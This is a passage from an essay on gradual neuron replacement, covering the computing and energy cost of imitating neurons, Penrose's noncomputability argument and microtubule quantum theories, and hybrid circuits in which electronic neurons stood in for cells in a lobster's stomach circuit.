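The power a chip needs depends on how much it has to compute. Beniaguev, Segev and London, in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; final version in *Neuron*, 2021), asked how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate one neuron. The neuron was itself simulated, using a detailed model of a large cell from rat cortex with a full dendritic tree. They sent this model random input spikes, recorded its output every millisecond and trained networks to predict that output.

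A network with a single hidden unit was enough for a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, but the detailed neuron required seven layers with 128 channels each. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the brain research center where the team worked, equates the larger network to 600 to 900 of the simple "point neurons" used in artificial networks. Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, whose effect at one synapse depends on the voltage that neighboring synapses produce. According to *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), a network with one hidden layer was enough when the synapses relied on AMPA receptors, which lack this dependence.

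The match was close but inexact. The network accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell body's voltage. Its score for predicting spikes was 0.991, which means that, given a random millisecond with a spike and another without, the network rates the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1 percent of the time. But most milliseconds contain no spike, so even rare false alarms add up. For the integrate-and-fire neuron, Beniaguev and colleagues allowed false alarms in 0.2 percent of the silent milliseconds, or about two per second, while a cortical neuron may fire only five times a second. Some of these false alarms may be real spikes that the network placed slightly too early or too late.

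The network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation, and later work made it much smaller. The original network had about 10 million adjustable parameters. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, reached the same accuracy on the same simulated cell with about 53,000. Their model keeps about 20 slowly fading internal values, much as a real neuron does. When they also grouped the inputs by dendritic branch, they needed only about 8,000 parameters. The number of parameters thus fell more than a thousandfold with no change in hardware, which shows that the original network was far larger than necessary.

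Suppose the smallest version performs about one multiplication per parameter every millisecond, or 8 million per second. Recent AI chips use roughly a picojoule per multiplication, so this would take 8 microwatts, which is 35,000 times a neuron's share of the brain's power. The total for 86 billion neurons would be 0.7 megawatts, not counting the energy needed to move data.

A real replacement would have to do more than either network. Both imitate the electrical behavior of a simulated cell that does not learn, and neither handles chemicals such as nitric oxide. In the standard version of the model by Spieler and colleagues, the slowest internal value fades over 150 milliseconds, but a part that learned would have to keep some changes for decades. The model also has 1,278 inputs, far fewer than many cortical neurons have. Nobody has measured how much larger a network would have to be to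 match a living cell in all these respects.

### Simulating every molecule

Other ways of imitating a neuron require far more resources. Cao notes that simulating even a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes massive computing resources. She suggests that this inefficiency could make some simulations "nomologically impossible in the time and space available."

A rough calculation supports her. Godfrey-Smith notes that water molecules inside a cell strike each larger molecule trillions of times per second. Simulations of this motion typically advance in steps of about two femtoseconds, or 500 trillion steps for each second of real time. If the neuron's 15,000 cubic micrometers contained only water, they would hold about 500 trillion molecules. Updating every molecule at every step would take 2.5 × 10²⁹ updates per second.

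Physics sets a minimum cost for this. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Even if each update erased only one bit, simulating one neuron in real time would require 750 megawatts, about the output of a large power station. The principle has a loophole, since a computer that never erased information could in principle avoid the cost, but nobody knows how to build one for a task like this. Otherwise, physical law rules out a replacement part that simulates every molecule inside the skull.

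A lookup table would be even less practical. To list a neuron's response to every possible pattern of spikes from 1,000 synapses over 100 milliseconds, with at most one spike per synapse in each millisecond, it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

But a replacement part does not have to work in either of these ways. A weather forecast doesn't follow every molecule of air, and the small network that Spieler and colleagues trained doesn't simulate molecules either. By Landauer's principle, a neuron's share of power, 0.23 nanowatts, is enough to erase 78 billion bits per second. If each of the network's 8 million multiplications per second erased a thousand bits, the erasures would need about a tenth of that power. Today's chips need 35,000 times a neuron's share for the same arithmetic because of how engineers build them, and physical law allows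 a much more efficient design.

Chirimuuta thinks adding realistic chemistry to a network the size of a brain would make the network impossible to run, but she acknowledges that someone still has to estimate whether the obstacle would be the energy available with current technology or the laws of physics. She also cites a 2018 model of the visual cortex in which a drastically simplified version performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

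A chip that tracks 100 chemical quantities at each of 10,000 synapses and updates them all every millisecond would perform a billion updates per second. If each update erases a thousand bits, the minimum power is 3 nanowatts, about 13 times the neuron's share. But many chemical levels change slowly, and updating them ten times a second would reduce the minimum to 0.03 nanowatts, which is within that share. These numbers are only illustrative, but even the larger one doesn't imply anything close to the planet-sized computer in Chirimuuta's example.

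### Thagard's energy argument

Thagard uses energy to argue against substrate independence, the view that thinking does not depend on any particular kind of material. He says that real information processing depends on energy and that energy depends on material substrates. Information processing therefore depends on material substrates, so substrate independence is false. He admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next, and he concludes only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

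"Depends on material substrates" can mean that a process needs some suitable material or that it needs one particular material. Thagard's first two steps support only the first, weaker claim, which defenders of substrate independence accept. Driving, for example, depends on energy, and the energy depends on what the car carries, such as gasoline or a battery, but both kinds of car can make the same journey.

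His examples better support a narrower point, that energy needs rule out many materials in practice. He says that a neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow, fragile and wasteful to be useful. He also cites a 2020 estimate that a brain-sized artificial network running on the computers of the time would need half a gigawatt, 25 million times what the brain uses. But he adds that brain-inspired chips are far more efficient. Because the figure depends so much on chip design, it cannot be a limit set by the laws of nature.

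Thagard objects to gradual replacement in particular because of the size of chips, their timing and the difficulty of substituting electrical energy for the chemical energy that neurons use. The difference in timing is mostly an advantage, since electronics is much faster than a neuron and a fast device can delay its output. Supplying the energy is difficult, but engineers have already made small fuel cells that run on glucose. Thagard is right that a set of replacement parts would probably not work if it used energy very differently from the original neurons, and the figures for heat show why. That is a reason to design parts that use less energy, but it doesn't show that such parts are impossible.

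### A computer outside the skull

The computing could also happen outside the brain. In a 2010 passage that Thagard quotes, Chalmers allows that the replacements might be processes in a computer "connected by some sort of transmission to a brain." Thagard's objection about the limited space in the skull applies only to the passage's other option, silicon circuits in the neurons' original places.

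Chalmers used the same idea in his argument about switching between two circuits. As Godfrey-Smith describes it, a backup controller made of ordinary computer hardware communicates with the body by radio. This computer could be as large and as hot as necessary. The 0.7 megawatts calculated above would be far too much inside a head, but a data center could easily handle it.

The speed of light only loosely limits how far away the computer can be. A radio signal travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a computer ten meters away adds a delay of less than a tenth of a microsecond. Even at 15 kilometers, the round trip takes only a tenth of a millisecond, which is one tick of the digital neuron's clock in the earlier example.

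Sending the data is harder. A chip that receives five spikes per second at each of 10,000 synapses must report 50,000 spikes per second. Identifying the synapse for each spike takes 14 bits, so the chip must send 700,000 bits per second. At 10 picojoules per bit, which would be very efficient for a radio, this takes 7 microwatts. The computing takes 8 microwatts, so a separate radio in every chip would save little energy.

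Fine wires or optical fibers would use less energy than radio, and most of the messages are unnecessary. If the outside computer is calculating the activity of two neighboring replacements, neither has to report the other's spikes. Only signals to and from living cells have to cross the link, so traffic falls as the last neurons are replaced.

As long as living neurons surround a part, the chemical work at its surface still has to happen inside the skull and needs power there. A neuron does this work within its cube and on a fraction of a nanowatt, so no physical law forbids doing it within those limits. It remains unknown whether a device that is not a living cell could do the same.

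Thagard offers artificial hearts as a warning. Surgeons implanted the first Jarvik heart in 1982, but he reports that decades later such hearts are still only temporary replacements because of immune rejection, limited durability and power supply problems. Brain implants could fail because of the same engineering problems. But a heart mainly has to pump blood and connects to only a few large vessels, whereas a replacement for a single cortical neuron might need 10,000 connections, some of which the living cells on the other side would keep moving.

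## Noncomputable physics

Some functions cannot be computed by any digital computer, however large or fast. If a neuron's behavior depended on one of them, no program could reproduce it, even with a data center outside the skull supplying the computing power. Chalmers mentions this possibility and thinks there is little evidence for it.

### What no program can calculate

The standard example is the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. The halting function takes a program and its input, and gives 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever.

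Suppose someone writes a program H that computes this function. They can write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Now suppose D runs on its own text. If D stops, H must have output no, which was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have output yes, which was also wrong. So H cannot exist.

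The halting function still has a definite value in every case. For any finite list of programs, some computer program can give all the right answers by storing them, but no single program can give the right answer for every program.

Here, a process is noncomputable if no Turing machine could calculate its behavior to any desired accuracy, even with unlimited time and memory. Seth uses a looser standard and counts continuous, random and chaotic processes as noncomputable. A computer can approximate a continuous process to any desired accuracy, follow a chaotic one for any finite time by using enough digits, and calculate the probabilities of a random one. A result is also computable even if calculating it would take impractically long. A program that compared every route through a thousand cities would run for longer than the sun will last, but it would finish if given enough time.

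It is an open question whether anything in nature is noncomputable in the strict sense. According to the "modest" physical Church-Turing thesis, as Seth states it, a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. According to the "bold" version, a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system does. Seth regards both as conjectures and finds the bold one unconvincing. His arguments are compatible with the modest one.

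For a digital replacement part, it would be enough if a Turing machine could calculate a neuron's outputs, or their probabilities, within the required tolerance. The modest thesis is too weak to guarantee this, because a neuron might behave noncomputably without computing anything. The bold thesis is stronger than necessary, since it covers the whole universe. Continuity, randomness and chaos give no reason to doubt that a machine could do this, so an opponent needs evidence of something more unusual in neurons.

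### Penrose's argument from mathematics

The physicist Roger Penrose thinks mathematics provides such evidence. In his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, he claims to give "a very clear-cut argument for a non-computational ingredient in our conscious thinking." *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (1995), a review of the book, traces the idea to the philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that a theorem by Kurt Gödel implies that no computer can simulate human intelligence.

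The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a computer can apply. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed that no consistent system F that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Penrose writes G(F) for the statement that F is consistent. This is a statement about halting, since it means that a program searching F's theorems for a contradiction will never stop.

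Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds two arguments in Penrose's book. The first starts from the assumption that some sound system F captures everything human mathematicians can prove. F cannot prove its Gödel sentence, G(F). But mathematicians could inspect F, see that its axioms are true and its rules valid, and conclude that F is consistent and therefore that G(F) is true. F would then not capture everything they can prove, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to any other system, so no program can do everything that mathematicians can.

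Chalmers objects that mathematicians might be unable to tell that F is consistent. F might be a program that simulates an entire brain, takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. One can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the simulation, and nobody could see that they were valid. Learning from brain scans that F was the right system wouldn't help, because the mathematicians would then be using information that F lacks. They might therefore be a sound system that cannot recognize its own soundness.

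Others object that human mathematicians aren't sound. In 1902, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege had built as a foundation for arithmetic. Penrose answers that he is talking about an idealized mathematician, and Chalmers is willing to grant him this.

In Penrose's second argument, a mathematician supposes "I am F", meaning that F captures all her powers of proof. She does not need to inspect F. She knows that she is sound, so on this supposition F is sound too, and so is F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F". She concludes that G(F′) is true. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′). But if she is F, then F′ should be able to prove everything she can work out from the supposition, including G(F′). This is a contradiction, so she is not F.

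Chalmers thinks this argument is much better than the first, but he blames the contradiction on the premise that she knows she is sound. That premise leads to a contradiction even if her mind is not a program. Let G be the sentence "I do not believe G." If she believed G, it would be false. She is certain that she never believes anything false, so she concludes that she does not believe G. But that conclusion is G itself, so she now believes G, which makes it false. On this view, people may be sound, but they cannot know it with complete certainty.

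Penrose (1996) replies that the contradiction disappears if one limits what the reasoner may assert. His argument needs only statements that a particular program never halts, and "I do not believe G" is not one of them. He imagines a reasoner that asserts exactly the true statements of this kind and so could trust all its own assertions without contradicting itself.

This shows that self-trust can be consistent, but it doesn't show that human mathematicians have the kind the argument requires. Penrose's imaginary reasoner is infallible by definition and is already noncomputable. A sound program could not prove its own consistency, but it could still rely on its methods because they had worked so far. Mathematicians' confidence in their own methods may be no different, and it can be misplaced, as Frege's was. Penrose needs mathematicians to have a certainty that no sound program could have,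 which is close to what he set out to prove.

He also expected computers to fall short in practice. In 1996, he did not believe a robot controlled by computation could keep up an "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" like the one he had invented for a robot mathematician. Digital computers now hold such conversations and prove theorems that had defeated human mathematicians. Their success removes much of the everyday evidence that mathematical understanding requires something beyond computation, but it doesn't refute the Gödel argument, which concerns everything mathematicians could prove in principle.

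### From mathematics to microtubules

If human behavior is noncomputable and physics governs the brain, some law of physics must be noncomputable. Penrose looks for it in an undiscovered theory that would unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity.

In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two places. In the standard account, the superposition changes smoothly until someone measures the object, and then it collapses at random to a single state. Penrose thinks that gravity causes this collapse and that it occurs without any observer. Mass curves spacetime, so a mass in two places would have to curve spacetime in two ways at once. He proposes that such a superposition is unstable and soon collapses.

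With the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggests that this happens in microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometers wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of 13 columns of the protein tubulin. In the proposal, known as orchestrated objective reduction, each tubulin molecule enters a superposition of two shapes. The superposition extends across many molecules and neurons until gravity makes it collapse. The collapse leaves one pattern of shapes, which changes the strength of synapses, perhaps in thousands of neurons at once.

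A larger superposition collapses sooner. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński estimate that one involving a billion tubulin molecules would last half a second. If a tenth of the tubulin in each neuron took part, the superposition would require about a thousand neurons.

Penrose explains that the noncomputable part would be which pattern results from the collapse, not when the collapse happens. He has no theory of how this outcome is determined. The outcome is random in the existing models closest to his own, and he calls his reasons for expecting it to be noncomputable "far from conclusive." He also accepts that no experiment could show directly that a physical process is noncomputable. Physicists would have to test the new theory in other ways and then study its mathematics, as they do when they ask whether a theory is deterministic.

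Penrose acknowledges that the Gödel argument also applies to "oracle machines", imaginary computers that can look up whether any ordinary program will ever halt. The physics this theory needs would therefore have to go beyond what these machines, or machines with still more powerful oracles, could compute. Since the argument rules out each new kind of machine in turn, it may have more to do with self-reference than with brains.

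Finding quantum effects in neurons would not show that neurons are noncomputable. A Turing machine can calculate the probabilities that standard quantum mechanics predicts, though it may be extremely slow. A general superposition of 300 two-state molecules takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers to describe, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So if neurons used large superpositions, a digital chip might lack the memory to replace them, even if Penrose is wrong about Gödel. It therefore matters whether such superpositions could survive in the brain.

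### How long a superposition could last

A superposition loses its quantum character through decoherence, in which its surroundings pick up information about it. When a water molecule bounces off an ion that is in a superposition of two places, the molecule's new path carries information about where the ion was. The ion then behaves as though it were in one place or the other.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly this would happen in a neuron. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and resting would have a million ions in two places about 10 nanometers apart. A single collision fixes an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometers, so one collision anywhere among the million would ruin the superposition. If each ion collides Λ times per second and there are N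 ions, the superposition lasts about

τ = 1/(NΛ).

The superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whether the ions collide with water molecules or with one another. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance traveling along a microtubule in a superposition of two positions. He estimated that the pull of a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, at least a hundred billion times longer. He added that a better-protected quantum system elsewhere in the brain would also lose its coherence as soon as it communicated with ordinary neurons.

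Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark about firing neurons, but object that he tested the wrong model of microtubules. Penrose and Hameroff propose a superposition of two tubulin shapes, not of two positions of a disturbance. Each atomic nucleus needs to shift by only about its own width between the two shapes. That is some ten million times less than Tegmark's 24 nanometers, so the two states differ much less in their effects on the surroundings. After making this change and treating tubulin's charges as electrically balanced pairs, Hagan and colleagues calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggest that a gel of actin, another structural protein, could shield bundles of microtubules and extend this to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second.

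They also point out that in Tegmark's formula, superpositions decay faster as the temperature approaches absolute zero, the opposite of what physicists observe. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 response, argues that this criticism is based on a mistake about the temperature range.

The reply shows that Tegmark's figure depends heavily on which superposition one considers. But its longest estimates assume a shield that nobody has shown to work. The tiny separation between the two states also creates a new problem, because heat constantly moves the atoms in a protein thousands of times farther than the width of a nucleus. It's hard to see how a choice between states that differ so little could change the strength of a synapse.

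### Microtubule experiments from 2024 to 2026

Nobody has directly measured how long such a superposition lasts in a microtubule. In *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026), Echternach, who is sympathetic to quantum biology, calls for this measurement as a necessary first step. Meanwhile, researchers have looked for signs of quantum effects in how microtubules handle light.

Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Echternach describes measurements by Babcock and colleagues, who found that assembled microtubules emit a larger share of the absorbed light than separate pieces of tubulin do. This is consistent with superradiance, in which many molecules emit light faster by emitting it together. Echternach cautions that the measurements may not require this explanation, and notes that two other reviews from 2026 leave open whether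 classical physics could account for them.

Simulations also give reason for caution. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) reports that superradiance disappeared in a model of a microtubule when the tryptophans pointed in random, or even partly random, directions. *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy* (2026) describes more realistic models, built from 3,100 snapshots of tubulin's changing shape. The variation in shape suppressed superradiance but had much less effect on the share of light emitted. A high share is therefore weak evidence of strong superradiance.

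These effects also differ from the ones that Penrose and Hameroff need, because they involve electrons in tryptophan rather than tubulin in two shapes. According to Echternach, electronic coherence lasts a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) or less. A spike lasts a billion times longer. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) cites measurements by Kalra and colleagues showing that absorbed energy travels an average of 6.6 nanometers through a microtubule, less than the length of one tubulin unit. The anesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometers, respectively.

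That reduction interests supporters of Penrose and Hameroff's theory because the theory implies that anesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum effects in microtubules. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether microtubules are involved. They gave eight male rats a drug that stabilizes microtubules and timed how long each took to lose consciousness under isoflurane, judged by when it could no longer turn over from its back. The researchers timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. The rats took 69 seconds longer on average after receiving the drug, and seven of the eight showed an increase.

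Every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have built up a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But when they left out eight outlying sessions, the likely size of the whole effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds. Four rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer by the end of their sessions, though over a longer period.

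*Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from 2026, reports that another group has since broadly replicated the finding with other drugs that affect microtubules. The review also describes a harder test, which is whether stronger anesthetics do more to disrupt quantum effects in microtubules. So far, only computer models have shown this pattern.

In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), Wiest, who also worked on the rat experiment, takes such results as support for Penrose and Hameroff's theory. But microtubules carry materials around the cell and help synapses to change, so a drug that stabilizes them could alter the response to an anesthetic without any quantum effect. Neither the rat studies nor the optical ones test whether anything in a neuron is noncomputable. Penrose explains why he still believes that consciousness goes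 beyond computable physics in a 2024 conversation, which the Foundational Questions Institute posted in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*

### Networks with unlimited precision

Neurons might also be noncomputable without a new theory of gravity. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that an idealized neural network could compute functions that no Turing machine can if its connection strengths, or weights, were infinitely precise.

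Their networks have a fixed, finite number of units. At each step, a unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. It outputs this sum, except that sums below 0 become 0 and sums above 1 become 1. If all the weights are ratios of whole numbers, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. If the weights can be any real numbers, then for every yes-or-no question about finite strings of bits, including the halting problem, some network computes the correct answer for every string. The number of steps it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the string.

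If the number of steps can grow only as a polynomial of the input's length, such as its square or cube, the networks are less powerful. They can answer exactly the questions that a Turing machine could answer in polynomial time if it were also given an "advice" string that depends only on the input's length and grows only polynomially with it. The networks can therefore still answer some questions that no Turing machine can answer without advice, even with unlimited time.

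The extra power comes from the weights. One could number all programs and define a weight whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. The network then reads the digits one at a time. But no method could produce such a weight, because calculating its digits would mean solving the halting problem. The network could have the right weight only by luck, and every digit would have to stay exactly right.

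In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that noise removes this advantage. Their theorem covers analog systems that work in steps, keep their states within fixed bounds, and answer correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. At every step, random noise spreads the system's state smoothly over a range of nearby values. However small the noise, such a system can recognize only patterns that a finite automaton can recognize, because the noise blurs neighboring states together and only finitely many remain reliably distinguishable. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, so it is weaker than a Turing machine. Maass and Sontag later proved that with common kinds of noise, such as bell-shaped Gaussian noise, an analog network cannot even recognize every pattern that a finite automaton can.

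Neurons are noisy enough for this to matter. Thermal noise alone, at about 4 microvolts in a range of 100 millivolts, would hide everything after roughly the first 14 binary digits of a single voltage reading. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the release of transmitter in whole packets is another obstacle, but it is less decisive because the timing of each release can still vary continuously.

Maass and Orponen's theorem applies only to systems that give reliable answers, so it does not cover a neuron that fires at random with a noncomputable probability. But such a probability would hardly affect behavior. Measuring a probability to *k* binary digits takes about 4ᵏ trials, so ten billion chances to fire over a lifetime would be enough to measure only about 17 digits. A chip whose probability was correct to 30 digits would be indistinguishable from the neuron in practice.

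### What a noncomputable neuron would rule out

Suppose neurons do depend on a noncomputable process that affects what they send to other cells. Then no ordinary program could predict a neuron's output for every possible history, and a digital part that relied on such a program would eventually produce the wrong output.

In principle, a large enough table could replace even a noncomputable neuron by listing the correct response to every possible history, because the neuron has a finite lifetime and its responses need to be matched only within a finite tolerance. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar objection to Penrose about people, arguing that a person produces only a finite amount of behavior in a lifetime and that any finite output could be produced by some program. Penrose replies that such a table would need exponentially more storage than the person it imitates, and that someone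 would first have to know the correct answers. His reply is convincing for neurons too, because even a table covering a tenth of a second would not fit in the universe. So if a neuron were noncomputable, no digital part that could exist would be able to replace it, for reasons that are partly logical and partly physical.

Noncomputable physics in neurons would not rule out artificial parts in general. If neurons exploited a special physical process, engineers could try to build a device that exploited the same process. In Penrose's theory, gravity causes collapse wherever enough mass is in superposition, not only in living cells. An artificial part might contain manufactured microtubules, or some other material in which the same kind of collapse occurs. Similarly, if neurons used infinitely precise quantities, an analog device might use them as well. Engineers could not program the right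 value into the device, but they might be able to copy it physically from the neuron. Nobody knows whether the laws of nature would allow a perfect copy, because those laws would already have to differ from the ones physicists know.

However, Penrose and Hameroff's proposal would change how neurons must be replaced. Chalmers's chip converts every incoming signal into digital form, which amounts to a measurement and would destroy a superposition shared with neighboring cells. An artificial part would have to join the superposition instead. If a thousand neurons share one quantum state, describing each neuron separately leaves out how they are linked, so the natural component to replace is the whole group.

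Replacing neurons in groups would still be gradual. With 86 billion neurons in groups of a thousand, it would take 86 million steps. It would be less gradual if the groups were larger, or if they overlapped and constantly changed membership, since there would then be no fixed group to remove.

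## What artificial neurons have replaced so far

Nobody has come close to replacing the tens of billions of neurons in a human brain. The best-known real replacement was of a single cell in a circuit that moves food out of a lobster's stomach.

### One cell in a lobster

The pyloric circuit of the California spiny lobster contains 14 neurons. They make muscles squeeze and relax in a repeating sequence, which pushes shredded food from the stomach toward the digestive tract. Each neuron fires in bursts of several spikes separated by pauses. Researchers know how the cells connect, and they can remove the circuit from the animal and study it in a dish of salt water. The rhythm starts with three cells joined by gap junctions, one called AB and two called PD.

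Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, connected an electronic neuron to living cells from this circuit. The device took AB's place in the exchange with an isolated pair of PD neurons, according to the group's follow-up paper, *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons* (Pinto, Varona and colleagues). *Physics and Medicine* (Abarbanel and Selverston, 2000) reports that with the cell missing, the remaining neurons fired too irregularly to control the muscles, and that the natural rhythm returned when the electronic neuron was connected.

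The device was an analog circuit whose voltages followed three equations:

dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y

dz/dt = μ(−z + S(x + h))

Here x is the membrane voltage, y is a fast current, z is a slow one, and I is a constant input. The researchers chose the other constants to match recordings. In the version that Pinto and colleagues describe, μ is about 0.002, so z changes slowly. It builds up while the neuron fires, and the term −dz pulls the voltage down until the burst ends. Then z falls during the pause until the next burst can start.

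The researchers used only three variables, very few for a living cell, because the voltage of an isolated pyloric neuron behaves as if only three to five independent quantities control it. The parts for the artificial neuron cost $7.50. Team member Rob Elson said in the UCSD (1999) announcement that they could "replace the neuron without getting lost in the details." For this job, at least, the artificial cell did not need the full detail of Chirimuuta's map as large as the empire.

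The artificial neuron did not have to be precise either. Pinto and colleagues used components with a tolerance of about 5 percent, far coarser than the rounding on a 16-bit chip. Connections between neurons amplify small errors in the cortex, but in the lobster they can reduce them. Selverston and colleagues (2000), in *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons*, found that a pyloric neuron called LP fires chaotically when isolated but regularly when it receives periodic pulses of current or an inhibitory connection from another neuron.

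If the circuit can steady an erratic living neuron, it can probably steady a mediocre copy of one, which makes the experiment easier to pass. A restored rhythm shows that the device was good enough for this circuit, but is weak evidence that the device would respond as AB does to inputs outside the rhythm.

The follow-up experiment also shows how much the researchers had simplified the job. Pinto and colleagues gave the device a fourth, even slower variable and coupled it to one PD neuron. AB and the other PD neuron were still present, so this time the device was an extra cell. The researchers had cut the nerve that brings signals from other parts of the nervous system and blocked the chemical synapses onto the PD neurons with a drug. They imitated a gap junction by measuring the voltage difference between the device and the living cell and passing equal and opposite currents into the two,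 so no molecules crossed between them.

When the coupling was on, the device and the neuron started and stopped their bursts together, but their individual spikes did not line up. Pairs of living pyloric neurons can behave the same way, so this is not necessarily a fault. Two of the electronic neurons did synchronize their spikes when Pinto and colleagues coupled them more strongly.

UCSD's announcement said the next step planned was to replace all the neurons gradually, which would have been Chalmers's scenario with 14 cells. Artificial and biological neurons had already worked together in a network before this experiment, although the announcement called it the first in which they did. Yarom had connected a neuron in a slice of brain tissue to a network of four electronic oscillators in *Rhythmogenesis in a hybrid system* (1991), and another group had put a computer-simulated neuron into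 the lobster's own circuit.

### How a computed current acts on a living cell

*Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, by Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues, used a method called the dynamic clamp, which solves a problem for any electronic neuron that sends signals to a living one. A real synapse opens channels, and the current through them depends on the receiving cell's voltage, which changes from moment to moment, so an electronic neuron can't imitate a synapse by delivering a fixed amount of current.

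An electrode measures the cell's voltage V. A computer subtracts it from E, the voltage at which current through those channels would stop, and multiplies the difference by the conductance g, which measures how easily current passes through the open channels. The electrode then injects the result,

I = g(E − V),

and the cycle starts again, thousands of times a second.

Suppose an excitatory synapse has a conductance of 10 nanosiemens and an E of 0 millivolts. When the cell is at −65 millivolts, the computer injects 0.65 nanoamperes. If other inputs have raised the voltage to −20 millivolts, it injects only 0.2 nanoamperes. A device that always injected 0.65 nanoamperes would deliver more than three times the correct current at that voltage. The computer calculates g for a synapse from the voltage of the sending neuron, which can be alive or simulated. For channels that open and close with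 voltage, it calculates g from the cell's own recent voltages.

In *The dynamic clamp comes of age*, Prinz, Abbott and Marder review tests of how well the dynamic clamp imitates real channels. In one, researchers applied the inhibitory transmitter GABA to a crab neuron and later imitated its effect with the clamp. Both lowered the cell's voltage and reduced its response to test pulses in the same way. Another test came closer to replacing a part. It used a neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* whose spikes widen when it fires repeatedly. Drugs that block two kinds of potassium channel stopped the widening. When the researchers used the clamp to add computed versions of the two currents, the widening returned, so the clamp had taken over the blocked channels' electrical work inside a living cell.

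Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues applied the method to a whole neuron. They built a computer model of LP from measurements of crab neurons and connected it to living cells in a lobster's circuit through artificial inhibitory synapses. The living LP neuron was still in place, and they adjusted the model until both fired at the same point in the cycle. When they then increased one of the model's conductances, the model fired more spikes in each burst, which delayed the next burst in the living PD neuron and slowed the whole rhythm. This showed that the living cells were responding to the model, and that a wrong setting in a single part could change the circuit's output.

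In later work that Pinto and colleagues describe, this group used a more detailed model with eight kinds of ion channel. At different times, the model replaced an LP, a PD or a PY neuron (PY is another type in the same circuit), and many features of the rhythm stayed accurate.

The method also works with vertebrate cells. Prinz and colleagues describe a living neuron from the thalamus that researchers connected to two artificial ones, one digital and one analog. Together they produced spindles, the bursts of waves that the thalamus normally generates during sleep. Other groups have connected electronics to larger pieces of tissue. Jung, Brauer and Abbas joined an analog chip to the isolated spinal cord of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, and got stable, persistent oscillations when signals passed both ways (*Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*).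 Gerasimova, Beltyukova and colleagues (2023) made a similar loop between an electronic circuit and slices of mouse hippocampus (*Living-Neuron-Based Autogenerator*). Neither of these circuits replaced particular cells that the researchers had removed.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues could update their model only every 0.7 milliseconds, about half the length of a spike. In *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, a 2026 study of retinal cells, the clamp updated every 25 microseconds, or 28 times as often.

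Other limits come from the electrode. It injects current in one place, usually the cell body, so it can only approximate synapses far out on the dendrites. It also supplies the current of calcium channels without the calcium, so the processes that calcium would have switched on inside the cell do not occur. The electrode can also disturb the cell. In leech neurons that normally fire in bursts, the leak around the electrode stopped the bursting until researchers used the clamp to cancel the leak.

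*Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, a 2016 review, points out that the need to put electrodes inside cells also limits this kind of experiment to one or a few living neurons. That is enough for a small lobster circuit, but a replacement for one cortical neuron would have to influence thousands of living cells, and nobody could put an electrode into each.

### Silicon neurons

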